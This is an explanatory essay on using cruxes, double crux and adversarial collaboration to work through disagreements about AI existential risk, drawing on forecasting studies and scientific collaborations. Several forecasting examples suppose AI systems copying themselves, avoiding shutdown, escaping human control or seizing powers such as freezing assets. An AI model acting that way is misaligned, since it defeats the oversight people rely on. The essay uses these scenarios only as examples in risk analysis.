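# Cruxes and adversarial collaboration in disagreements about AI risk

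## What is a crux, and why look for one in the dispute over AI risk?

People who have thought hard about artificial intelligence disagree widely about how likely it is to destroy humanity. In April 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked eleven skeptics and eleven people concerned about AI risk how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median answer was 0.10% among the skeptics and 25% in the concerned group. The institute had picked the members because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence about opinion at large. But it shows how far apart informed people can be even when they share a written definition of the question.

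*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's March 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and, for at least a million years, keeps either world output under $1 trillion a year or the population under one million. This is narrower than the phrase suggests. An AI-designed plague that killed most people and left the rest to rebuild over a few centuries would not count. On this wording, neither would a future in which AI systems held all the power and billions of people lived comfortably under them. Other studies use different thresholds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) has a question about world population falling below 5,000, for example, so figures from different studies often describe different events.

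Each side in a disagreement like this can look for its cruxes, the claims its view depends on, to find where the two views differ. The two sides can also investigate together under agreed rules, which scientists call adversarial collaboration. The 2023 exercise combined both methods over eight weeks.

Waiting until 2100 to see whether a catastrophe happens would settle very little. The median skeptic gave a 99.9% chance that none would happen by then, and the median concerned participant gave 75%, so seventy-seven years without one would favor the skeptic by a ratio of only about four to three. If a catastrophe did happen, hardly anyone would be left to compare the forecasts. Anyone who wants to learn something sooner needs claims about the near future that bear on the distant one.

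There is some reason to think such claims exist. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opposing experts' arguments, separates disputes about what AI will do from disputes about what is desirable. It finds that experts in the extinction debate disagree about AI's trajectory and its consequences, and hardly at all about values. The comparison covers few debates, but if the pattern holds more widely, observations could in principle change people's minds.

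### What a forecast of a single event says

A 25% forecast for a catastrophe that can happen only once is a degree of confidence rather than a frequency, since there is only one Earth to observe. The forecaster expects the catastrophe about as strongly as they would expect to draw the one marked ball from an urn of four.

People also disagree about whether a single number can express that confidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. A third of the visible sides have stars, so 1/3 is a fair estimate of the chance of rolling one. But the hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. This uncertainty comes from ignorance of the hidden sides rather than from the randomness of the roll, and Lohn argues that most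 of the uncertainty in forecasts of AI catastrophe also comes from ignorance.

Lohn therefore splits an expert's confidence into three shares that add up to one: evidence for the catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is the share for, divided by the sum of the shares for and against. A forecast of 25% could come from someone who claims to know a good deal, with shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or from someone who claims to know almost nothing, with shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. A skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25% could even assign the same share to evidence for catastrophe (0.0005 each) and differ only over the evidence against it. He does not think this describes the two groups of 2023, but he argues that no one can rule it out from the probabilities alone.

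The objection has merit, though Lohn concedes that his remedy also asks experts to quantify the unknowable. Asking forecasters how far new evidence would move their estimates can provide part of what he wants. Modest evidence should move a 25% forecast a long way if it rests mostly on ignorance, but hardly at all if it already rests on a great deal of evidence.

Forecasters call such a shift updating: changing a probability in response to evidence or argument. A conditional forecast is an update stated in advance, the probability a person gives to the ultimate question on the supposition that some other event does or does not happen. Rosenberg and colleagues use an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will go up to 28%, and if it does not, she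 will come down to 15.7%. Her two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, have to average out to her present view:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

People can read a conditional forecast in two ways. Suppose a forecaster says that the risk is higher if the United States passes strict AI laws by 2030. The forecaster could mean that the laws would do harm, but is more probably thinking of a world where Congress passes them after AI has already done something alarming. The first reading isolates the effect of the event, with all else equal. The second includes everything the event would reveal about the world. It is more useful to someone who wants to know what to watch for, because an observer in 2030 will see the laws together with the conditions that led to them.

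### Percentage points and odds

The size of the gap between the skeptic's 0.10% and the concerned participant's 25% depends on how it is measured. The difference is 24.9 percentage points, about the same as between 50% and 75%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 250. The odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, are 1 to 999 for the skeptic and 1 to 3 for the concerned participant, a ratio of 333.

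Odds have the advantage that evidence acts on them in a uniform way. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a world that is not multiplies anyone's odds by ten, wherever they started. Suppose the median skeptic and the median concerned participant see the same observation and agree completely about its strength:

| | Skeptic | Concerned | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
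|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 333 |
| After tenfold evidence for catastrophe | 0.99% | 76.9% | 75.9 | 333 |
| After tenfold evidence against it | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3.2 | 333 |

Measured in percentage points, the alarming observation triples the disagreement and the reassuring one nearly eliminates it. Yet the ratio between the two sides' odds stays the same in both cases, because evidence that both sides weigh identically multiplies their odds by the same factor. Only evidence that they weigh differently can bring that ratio closer to one.

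The same effect makes small probabilities easy to misread. A change from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the odds, while a change from 15% to 18% raises them by only about a quarter, despite being larger in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues adopted a logarithmic scale for this reason. The blog post *log odds are better than probabilities* makes the same point about high probabilities, using the example of a program that sorts items into classes. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy is a small improvement, but going from 89% to 99%, also a gain of ten points, removes ten of every eleven errors.

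Odds are the better measure of how much evidence a change of mind requires, but someone deciding how much to spend on safety should look at the change in percentage points, because expected harm is proportional to probability. A fall from 25% to 15% removes a hundred times as much expected loss as a fall from 0.10% to zero.

### Cruxes, double cruxes and the work of opponents

The word "crux" in this sense comes largely from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. CFAR defines a crux for a person's belief as a claim that, if they learned it was false, would be enough to make them give up the belief. Suppose a skeptic thinks extinction by 2100 is very unlikely because killing every last human is too hard. That difficulty is a crux if the skeptic would change their mind on learning that killing everyone was easy. The two sides may argue at length about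 the difficulty even if it isn't a crux, because the skeptic would keep the belief for another reason.

Forecasters use a version of the concept in which a question can be more or less of a crux. The copying-and-shutdown question is a crux for Alice because her two conditional forecasts, 28% and 15.7%, are far apart. If she had answered 20% in both cases, the question would not be a crux for her, however interesting she found it.

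A double crux is a claim that the two sides disagree about and that is a crux for both. The term also refers to the conversational method CFAR teaches for finding one. One candidate in the AI debate is the claim that people can keep advanced AI under control as it develops. *Why They Disagree* identifies this as the underlying disagreement between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who doubts the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks extinction is very likely.

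In a perfect case, with invented numbers, both parties put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if humans lose control of AI and at practically zero if they do not. The skeptic gives loss of control a 0.2% chance, and the other party gives it 50%. Their overall estimates are then 0.1% and 25%, the medians of the 2023 exercise. They disagree only about control, so settling that question would bring their estimates together. Real disagreements may be less tidy. The skeptic may doubt both that AI will escape control and that an escaped AI could kill everyone, in which case settling the question of control would leave much of the gap.

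In adversarial collaboration, a practice from the sciences, opposing scientists "jointly design decisive tests" (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). According to Rosenberg and colleagues, each side must show that it can state the other's view without caricature, and both must agree, before any data come in, on what kind of evidence would shift each side's view. For example, two researchers who disagree about whether AI models resist shutdown would design the experiment together and record beforehand which results would support each side. No laboratory can test for extinction by 2100, so on that question opponents have to rely largely on forecasting questions whose answers will become known over time.

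Such questions need operationalization, which means turning a vague claim into a question with a date and rules for deciding the answer. Two opponents can't check a claim like "AI will take power away from people." McCaslin and colleagues turned a worry of this sort into a question that resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several listed things, such as freezing assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

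The 2023 exercise had to define even the word "causes" in "AI causes a catastrophe". More than 80% of a panel of researchers would have to believe that the catastrophe would not have occurred without developments in AI after 2022. Under this rule, a nuclear war might count if AI had been indispensable to starting it.

CFAR puts clarifying terms at the start of any conversation about cruxes, because some disagreements vanish once the terms are clear. If two people haven't agreed on what it means for an AI to resist being shut down, a concerned person may picture a system that defies governments, while a skeptic may picture a glitch that technically satisfies the wording. They then give different conditional forecasts about different events.

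Nine of the eleven skeptics in the 2023 exercise were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, awards the title, though researchers sometimes extend it to people with a comparable record. A superforecaster might earn it on questions such as whether a given model will lead a given benchmark next December. Questions in the company's own competition stayed open for an average of 214 days. A forecast for 2100 looks more than a hundred times as far ahead, and nobody has a track record of forecasting over that span.

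### What a search for cruxes can produce

Searching for cruxes can be useful even when it doesn't lead to agreement, though people who recommend it often have that aim. Agreement is easy to measure by checking whether the gap between the two sides' forecasts has shrunk after the search. But the gap can also shrink for reasons unrelated to cruxes, such as both sides reading the same news or one side deferring to the other.

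Looking for a crux can also produce mutual understanding, even without agreement. Two people understand each other when each can state the other's case in terms the other accepts and knows which claims it depends on. They could do this perfectly while their forecasts still differed 250-fold. CFAR counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone has settled it, because the two people now share a belief about what their disagreement depends on. Scientists who have worked with their opponents report something similar. One participant quoted in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* said the studies had shown "when my collaborator's intuition holds and when mine" does. Neither had to give up a theory to learn this.

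A search for a crux can also produce a list of dated questions whose answers are worth waiting for, each with the conditional forecasts that both sides have recorded. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on a forecasting website, is a list of this kind. It pairs the question of whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people with four nearer indicators, and anyone can forecast the combinations. Such a list is valuable if the answers would shift people's views by a useful amount, and if people then change their views as they said they would. Checking the second condition takes years. The opponents don't have to agree today, or even understand each other very well, since a person can record an honest conditional forecast without understanding why the other side's is different.

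Each of these results needs different evidence. If the participants still disagree after two months, that is evidence that searching for a crux doesn't persuade people. It is much weaker evidence about whether they understood each other, and almost no evidence about whether they chose the right things to watch.

### Cruxes and red flags

In conversation, people often call something a crux if it would change their mind dramatically, without asking how likely it is to happen. CFAR's definition allows this because it concerns only what would follow if the claim turned out false. Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a red flag if it would greatly raise a person's estimate of the risk, and a green flag if it would greatly lower it, however improbable the event is. They reserve "crux" for questions that matter in expectation, where the size of a change is weighted by its likelihood. As McCaslin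 and colleagues explain, an event that would cause a large update scores low if the forecaster thinks it vanishingly unlikely.

An imaginary forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. She sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI system will kill a hundred thousand people by 2030, which would raise her forecast to 50%. She also sees a 30% chance that some government will have to shut down an AI that has copied itself onto outside computers, which would raise her forecast to 2%. The mass killing would change her forecast far more if it happened, but it is so unlikely that she should expect the answer to shift her forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. For the shutdown question, the average shift is about 0.6 points, counting both the rise if it happens and the slight fall if it doesn't. This makes the shutdown question about six times as good a crux.

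The right sense of "crux" depends on the purpose. A government writing an emergency plan needs the red flags, because it has to know which events should trigger a response, even unlikely ones. Two people who hope the next few years will show which of them is closer to the truth should prefer questions whose answers they expect to matter.

The two senses must differ for someone with a very low forecast, because any event that would raise the forecast sharply has to be one they consider unlikely. A skeptic at 0.10% can name events that would raise the forecast to 10%, but cannot consistently give any of them more than a 1% chance of happening, since a greater chance would already put the present forecast above 0.10%.

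## How does double crux work, and where does it break down?

Double crux began as a class at CFAR's workshops. Duncan Sabien, one of the instructors, wrote the first full public explanation in 2016, and it appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, in January 2017. He wrote that people who disagree tend to repeat their conclusions to each other, decide that the other person is stupid or biased, or agree to disagree. Agreeing to disagree keeps the peace but doesn't resolve the question.

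Double crux relies on people knowing the structure of their own beliefs much better than an opponent can guess it. In an ordinary argument, each side hides that structure. Sabien points out in *Double Crux*, a later chapter for CFAR's handbook, that a debater may bury the real reason for a view among ten others so that the opponent wastes time on those. In double crux, the two people tell each other which reason to attack.

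Double crux works best when both people know the method and have agreed to use it. CFAR warns that if only one does, a request to discuss underlying reasons can sound like a trap to someone who is already angry. Both people also need to be able to consider that they might be wrong, and to believe that the question has a true answer even if nobody can find it.

### A worked example: pausing AI

Ingrid wants the government to pause AI development and Ben doesn't. Both of them are invented, as are their numbers.

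They start by making the disagreement concrete. Ben has been picturing a ban on all AI research, while Ingrid only wants to stop the largest training runs, so part of his objection disappears once she explains. They agree to discuss whether the United States should, for two years from January 2027, forbid companies to train any model with more computing power than the largest existing one used. CFAR recommends arguing about actions like this one, because people find it easier to judge whether to do something than whether one thing is better than another. It also recommends putting numbers on probabilities. Sabien retells the story of Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst in the 1950s whose team had agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. Kent found that some of them meant a 20% chance and others 80%.

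Next, each of them lists cruxes alone, so neither is swayed by the other's. Ingrid writes that an AI trained in the next two years could escape human control, and that China would stop too if the United States did. Ben writes that China would carry on, and that the pause would cost American companies billions. But when he asks himself whether he would support a pause that cost nothing, he finds he wouldn't, because he thinks it would achieve nothing. He likes to use the cost as an argument, but Ingrid could spend an hour refuting it without changing his mind.

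Then they compare lists. Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR, breaks this step into four moves in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, usually with a third person as facilitator. The facilitator restates Ingrid's claim to check that everyone understands it, then asks whether she would change her mind if it were false. The facilitator then asks Ben whether he believes the claim and whether he would change his mind if it were true.

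They first consider the claim that an AI could escape control in the next two years. Ingrid would stop supporting the pause if she learned that this was false, so it is a crux for her. Ben doubts the claim, but it isn't a crux for him, because he would oppose the pause even if it were true. He expects Chinese developers to build the same system anyway.

The claim about China is a double crux, because Ben and Ingrid disagree about what China would do, and each would change their mind about a pause if the other turned out to be right. Ben would support a pause if China joined, since he thinks the danger justifies a short wait if everyone waits. Ingrid would stop supporting a pause if China ignored it.

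Arithmetic shows why the two claims behave differently. Suppose Ingrid and Ben both think the pause helps only if the danger is real and China stops too, and both would support it if it had more than a 10% chance of helping. Ingrid thinks there is a 60% chance that the danger is real and a 70% chance that China stops. If the two are independent, her estimates give the pause a 42% chance of helping. Ben's estimates are 20% and 5%, which give it a 1% chance.

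| Chance that the pause would help | Ingrid | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 42% | 1% |
| After learning that the other person is right about the danger | 0% | 5% |
| After learning that the other person is right about China | 0% | 20% |

Finding out he was wrong about the danger would move Ben from 1% to 5%, still below his threshold, but finding out he was wrong about China would take him over it.

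Neither of them can look up what China would do, so they repeat the process one level down. Ingrid thinks China would keep to a treaty that inspectors could enforce. Ben thinks a government could hide a training run in any large data center, so neither country would trust the other. Their new double crux is whether inspectors can detect a hidden training run, and people can test that. One team could hide a large run in a working data center ten times while a team of inspectors looked for it. Ingrid and Ben agree that the inspectors pass if they find it at least eight times.

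Before the test, Ben and Ingrid write down what they will conclude from each result. If the inspectors pass, Ben will raise his estimate of the chance that China stops from 5% to 60%. That gives the pause a 12% chance of helping, enough for him to support it. If the inspectors fail, Ingrid will lower her estimate from 70% to 10%. That gives the pause a 6% chance of helping, and she will stop supporting it. As with Alice's forecasts in the earlier example, each person's estimates after a pass and a fail, weighted by how likely they think each result is, must average to their current estimate. Ben can therefore give the inspectors at most about an 8% chance of passing, while Ingrid must give them at least two-thirds, so the result will surprise one of them.

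CFAR calls another check resonating. Each person imagines losing the argument and notices any reluctance to change their mind. Ingrid imagines reading that the inspectors missed six runs out of ten. If she would still want the pause, she has a reason that isn't on her list, and they need to go back and find it.

If all goes well, Ingrid and Ben will agree about the pause whichever way the test comes out. They will still put the danger at 60% and 20%, because whether a training run can be hidden from inspectors has no bearing on whether AI can escape control. Two people can therefore agree on what to do while their forecasts stay far apart. The participants in the 2023 exercise couldn't resolve their disagreement this way, because they disagreed about a probability itself.

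### What goes wrong in practice

In real conversations, each of the four moves can take fifteen minutes, and Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours. Most of that time is spent calming people down and translating what one person says into terms the other can use.

The crux people find can also be useless. Two people in one of Tyre's sessions disagreed about whether advertising does more harm than good, and the crux they found was how bad the harmful parts of advertising are. A different answer to that question would have changed their minds, but the question only restated their disagreement. "Is advanced AI dangerous?" would be an equally poor crux for an argument about extinction. Ingrid and Ben made progress because each step took them closer to something observable.

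Some people won't consider the hypothetical at all. Asked to suppose that vaccines cause autism, they may simply reply that vaccines don't. Tyre grants that this is a difficulty, and that it gets worse in public, where a casual listener can mistake "that would change my mind" for an endorsement. He recommends offering one's own cruxes first and being sincerely curious, which is easier in private.

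People can also discuss a question when they need outside information to answer it. One reader of Sabien's chapter describes practitioners trying to work out whether something like a surgeon's cut was correct. None of them knew any medicine, and they searched their existing beliefs for a crux when they could have opened a textbook. Ingrid and Ben would have the same problem if they relied on discussion to settle what inspectors can detect.

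### Beliefs that rest on many considerations

The most serious objection is that cases like Ingrid and Ben's are rare. Lewis (2017) argues in *Contra double crux* that on difficult questions, reasonable people usually weigh many considerations, none of them decisive. An atheist may think the existence of evil is the best argument against God, yet remain an atheist after learning that this argument fails, because there are others. A single claim rarely decides the matter for one person, and much more rarely for both. Lewis had a bet with a friend about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, was doing good research. He expected to change his mind if he lost, but didn't think his friend would necessarily do the same.

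In the debate that followed, Lewis proposed a way to check whether people who name a crux really have one. If giving up claim C would force someone to give up belief B, they should be at least as confident in C as in B. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60% sure that it would cause a recession, cannot consistently call the recession a crux. Lewis offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would fail this check.

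The check is a little too strict because it treats the belief as certainly false if C were false. Most people would say they had changed their mind once their confidence in the belief fell below 50%. By that looser standard, someone who is 60% sure of C can be up to 80% sure of the belief, but the tax example still fails.

The median skeptic of 2023 was 99.9% sure that AI would not cause a catastrophe by 2100. By the same reasoning, even on the looser reading, a crux for that belief has to be a claim the skeptic holds with at least 99.8% confidence, and few claims about the future of AI deserve that much. A skeptic could more plausibly arrive at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe by believing that three independent obstacles would all have to fail, each with a 10% chance of failing. Learning that one had failed would raise the forecast only to 1%, so none of the three is a crux in CFAR's sense,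 even though the skeptic may be entirely reasonable.

CFAR advises people who each have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient" to say so and carry on as best they can. Tyre describes a different procedure for such cases in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*. The participants write down all the key considerations and discuss them one at a time. They need paper and a firm facilitator, because people keep jumping to another consideration unless they can see that someone has recorded it and will come back to it.

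Tyre also thinks that a long list of reasons sometimes has a single belief behind it. Someone can have many reasons to think that a dropped stone accelerates at 9.8 meters per second squared, such as textbooks and school experiments, but all of them stop mattering if the person turns out to be on the Moon. Two people arguing about AI might go through a dozen considerations without noticing that one of them pictures AI as a tool and the other as a rival. This reply is plausible for some disagreements, but it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

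Lewis prefers a method he has seen good philosophers use. They rank the considerations by how much each would change their confidence and by how open they are to changing their minds about it. They discuss the most promising one first and move on when the next looks more useful. Neither person needs to find a decisive consideration, and different considerations can move each of them.

This is close to the forecasters' version of a crux, which comes in degrees. A skeptic who sees three obstacles should be interested in any of them, because learning that one had failed would multiply the skeptic's forecast by ten. Lewis's argument is therefore a strong objection to searching for one claim that settles the whole disagreement, but a much weaker objection to searching for questions whose answers would change people's views.

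### Is it just the cooperative mood?

Lewis also doubts that looking for cruxes is what helps. Double crux asks people to be curious, assume good faith and admit that they may be wrong. People who do all that will have a better conversation whatever method they use, and he thinks looking for cruxes adds nothing further.

Sabien replied that asking people what would change their minds makes them more open-minded because it gives them something to do, while telling them to be open-minded does not. On this view, it matters little whether they find a perfect double crux.

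In an informal comparison at one CFAR workshop, instructors taught half the group double crux and discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double crux half did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But the instructors noticed that only the double crux half had been told to turn their disagreement into concrete observations or predictions. That instruction could explain the difference, and people can follow it without looking for cruxes. Tyre, who has taught the method most, has the impression that about 60% of its power comes from being specific.

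People may also benefit from considering the other side without looking for cruxes. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people argue either for their own side of an issue or for the opposite side, in a debate or in writing, while peers judged how well they did. Arguing for the opposite side reduced both hostility toward opponents and polarization in people's positions. This makes Lewis's suspicion more credible, because double crux also involves taking the opponent's perspective, though the study didn't test double crux itself.

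### When the two sides trust different evidence

Suppose Ingrid and Ben go back to the danger itself, which Ingrid puts at 60% and Ben at 20%. Ingrid relies on a theoretical argument that a capable system with almost any goal would resist being shut down. Ben gives such arguments little weight until someone has observed the behavior in a system that matters. They trace their disagreement down two levels, to the question of how much an untested argument should count. An experiment on today's models may not help, because the two would disagree about what it implied for later ones.

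CFAR requires both people to believe that there is a true answer, but that doesn't give them a shared way to find it. Its handbook cites Robert Aumann's theorem that ideal reasoners should come to agree, which holds only under idealized assumptions.

Ingrid and Ben can sometimes still make progress, because a standard of evidence rests partly on facts. They could collect past warnings about new technologies that rested mainly on theory and count how many came true. They might well argue about which warnings were comparable, but they could look up the relevant facts. They could also leave the matter alone. According to Lewis, philosophers often recognize that their disagreement about the foundations of ethics is a double crux for some practical question, but they discuss something else because neither side expects to give up a whole ethical theory in one conversation.

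If they get no further, Ingrid and Ben can at least agree that the danger is serious if untested arguments deserve a lot of weight, and modest if they don't. Sabien would count that as success, but the agreement doesn't give them an event to watch for.

### What evidence is there that it works?

The handbook chapter lists its status as "Preliminary/tentative" and adds that the technique "has yet to receive formal study." Most of the evidence comes from CFAR's workshops, where participants paired off, looked for something they disagreed about and had about twenty minutes to try the method, with staff nearby to help. Of 124 people who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, 49% said they had found a double crux. That share is surprisingly high if Lewis is right that double cruxes are rare, but the participants chose their own topics and judged their own success.

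Workshop participants rated the value of the conversation at 7.8 out of 10 on average. Those who had found a double crux gave it 8.1, and those who hadn't gave it 7.6. The gap was larger between people who had easily found an interesting disagreement (8.1) and people who had struggled to find one (7.1), so having something good to argue about seems to have mattered at least as much as finding the crux. The participants had chosen to come, often at considerable expense, and were rating the exercise in front of the people who taught it. Lewis compares such testimony to that of satisfied patients of alternative medicine, and it is hard to see why it should count for much more.

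*Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques*, a proposal posted on LessWrong, describes a better test. Participants recruited online would give probabilities for the answers to multiple-choice questions, and the experimenter would pair people who disagreed. Some pairs would get no advice, some would get general advice about treating each other as partners, and some would take a short course in double crux. They would talk for at least half an hour and then give new probabilities, with more money for more accurate ones. Including pairs with only general advice would address Lewis's second objection. If they did as well as the pairs trained in double crux, the cooperative mood would be enough to explain the result, provided the course had taught the method. To check that it had, experienced users of double crux would rate the conversations without knowing how well each group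 had done.

The experimenter would measure whether each pair had moved closer together and, separately, how far each person's odds had moved toward the right answer. A pair could agree completely by the end and still do badly on the second measure if one person had talked the other into a mistake. For questions about 2100, the experimenter can only take the first measurement today.

The pilot would have needed about thirty people in each group. Nobody appears to have published results from it, or from any other controlled test of double crux.

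## Do adversarial collaborations in science change the collaborators' minds?

Nobody has run a controlled test of adversarial collaboration either, but scientists have used it on real disputes since at least 1988, and some have described afterwards how much their views changed. Unlike people doing double crux, who mostly discuss what they already believe, adversarial collaborators collect new evidence together, as Ingrid and Ben would by testing the inspectors.

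The 1988 dispute was about whether people do better when they help to set their own goals. Gary Latham thought this made little difference to their commitment or performance, while Miriam Erez thought it mattered, and both had studies to support their views. According to SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, each systematically reviewed the other's studies. They then ran a series of experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator.

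Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman thought their method was new when they named it "adversarial collaboration" in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). After Locke told them about the earlier study, they apologized to him and his colleagues in an *Erratum* (2001).

### The Linda problem

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked people to rank statements about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

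Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was causing some of these errors. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means everyone in either group. People who estimate how many women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists" might likewise be counting both groups. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted that the error would vanish, while Kahneman predicted it would persist. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

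Different groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description. A group made the error if its average for the combined description was clearly higher than another group's average for bank tellers alone. In two of the three experiments, the students also estimated how many fit other categories, such as high school teachers.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | Combined, with "and" | Combined, with "and are" |
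|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one other category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2: no other categories | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3: five other categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment. For the second, Hertwig proposed removing the other category, and his prediction held. For the third, Kahneman proposed adding several categories and asking students to rank them first, and the error returned. None of the three researchers had expected the wording to matter only when students judged a single category.

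Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had conclusively refuted Hertwig's explanation, though the second was "a complete surprise" to him. Hertwig still thought ambiguity explained the second, but he accepted that it was only one cause of the error. Kahneman accepted that people do not always judge by resemblance. The paper opens by saying that its authors did not agree at the start, "nor do they agree now." They proposed judging such projects by whether they produce surprising results and testable new hypotheses.

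Outside researchers Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a title that states a conclusion in Kahneman's favor. Kahneman came to expect little from the opponents in such projects. "People don't change their minds," he said in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge.

### How opponents set up a collaboration

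The 2001 paper includes an eight-step protocol, and later researchers have added to it. The opponents start by stating the dispute fairly. In slides for the American Society for Nutrition (2022), the psychologist Cory Clark advises them to keep defining the disagreement and the competing views until everyone accepts the definitions. Agreeing on definitions can end some disputes by itself, as in double crux.

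Next, they design a study together. Each side looks for results that would change its mind "at least to some extent," and explains in advance how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. This is close to a search for a double crux, except that an arbiter records the answers so nobody can argue later about what they predicted. Clark also recommends preregistration, which means filing the study and analysis plans before collecting data.

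The arbiter, a colleague whom both sides trust, settles disputes over the design, controls the data, and can publish with one side if the other stops cooperating. The opponents accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more. They publish a joint article, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree. The protocol also calls for deadlines, because delay "is likely to breed discord."

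Clark now runs the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania with Philip Tetlock, who is known for his research on superforecasters. Penn Today's *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* describes how the project helps scientists with competing views design joint research. Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) argue in *Keep your enemies close* that a researcher can follow preregistration and similar reforms and still choose a definition that protects a favorite theory. In an adversarial collaboration, an opponent has to approve the definition and can object to it.

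### What the collaborators report

Calvin Isch, Tetlock and Clark tried to find every published adversarial collaboration and contacted 87 people from 18 projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) reports the answers of the 29 people, from 13 projects, who replied. Asked about changes of mind, about ten people (34%) reported that someone had updated, about seven (24%) reported no updating, and about twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

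The survey asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so the 34% who said yes had not necessarily changed their own minds. They said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved toward them. Five respondents complained that their opponent had not moved far enough.

None of the 29 respondents said that the results fit the opponent's view better than their own. If a third of the projects had produced a clear loser, and both sides had been equally likely to reply, about four of the 26 respondents who weren't arbiters should have reported losing. Perhaps clear losers are rarer than that, or they didn't reply, or they don't think they lost. The three arbiters favored the first explanation. One had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but thought that no results so far had warranted it, since they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

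Some of the smaller changes were still substantial. One respondent's team discovered that a decision in its own analysis had partly caused the contradiction between the two sides. Many respondents became more skeptical of behavioral research in general after seeing how easily a study's design can favor the argument its author wants to make.

Everyone who replied to the survey came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to completion. The researchers also contacted the collaborators on one failed project, which had ended in separate papers, but none of them replied. Other failed projects probably left no trace in the published literature, and scientists who suspect that their theory is weak may refuse to take part at all. The survey therefore misses people who quit when the results go against them and people who would never agree to such a project. Both groups are probably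 less willing than average to change their minds. But people who finished and lost may have been reluctant to discuss it, which would make changes of mind look rarer than they were.

The same problem affects the more positive findings. Most respondents reported little or no conflict and thought the work was better than their other research. Twenty-seven of the 29 would collaborate with an opponent again, though nine of them only under particular circumstances. These answers show that a collaboration can go well for people who choose their opponents carefully, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if journals required feuding scientists to work together. The survey also relied on memory, since nobody had recorded the respondents' confidence before and after their collaborations.

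### Are conservatives more rigid than liberals?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, whether both groups are equally rigid, or whether rigidity is greatest at the political extremes. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view.

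The team began by listing 44 ways of measuring rigidity, and rejected any that even one member considered flawed or biased. The only one left was how little people change their beliefs in response to evidence. The team then tested possible questions on about 2,000 people to find political statements and sources that favored neither side. For example, the statement that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents was paired with the statement that state economies do better under Republican governors.

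In the main studies, participants rated how accurate such statements were from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. The first study had 2,455 participants and the second had 3,726, including extra people from the political extremes. A team member who had neither helped design the studies nor led research supporting any of the three views analyzed the data.

Liberals raised their ratings by 20.4 points on average in the first study and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved less than moderates, but all of these differences were very small.

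The whole team agreed on the size and direction of the effects but accepted that people could interpret them in two ways. People who believe conservatives are more rigid can point out that the difference went the same way in both studies, while those who believe the two sides are equally rigid can point out that it was close to zero.

The opponents had chosen not to agree in advance on how large a difference would matter, partly because earlier research offered no clear benchmark. Ingrid and Ben, by contrast, decided that eight detections out of ten would count as a pass, so neither could reinterpret a score of seven later. Any threshold for rigidity would have been somewhat arbitrary, but without one, both sides could accept every number and keep their theories. The team did conclude that researchers, "including us," may need to update their beliefs, and should study when ideology predicts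 rigidity instead of which side is more rigid.

### Testing two theories of consciousness

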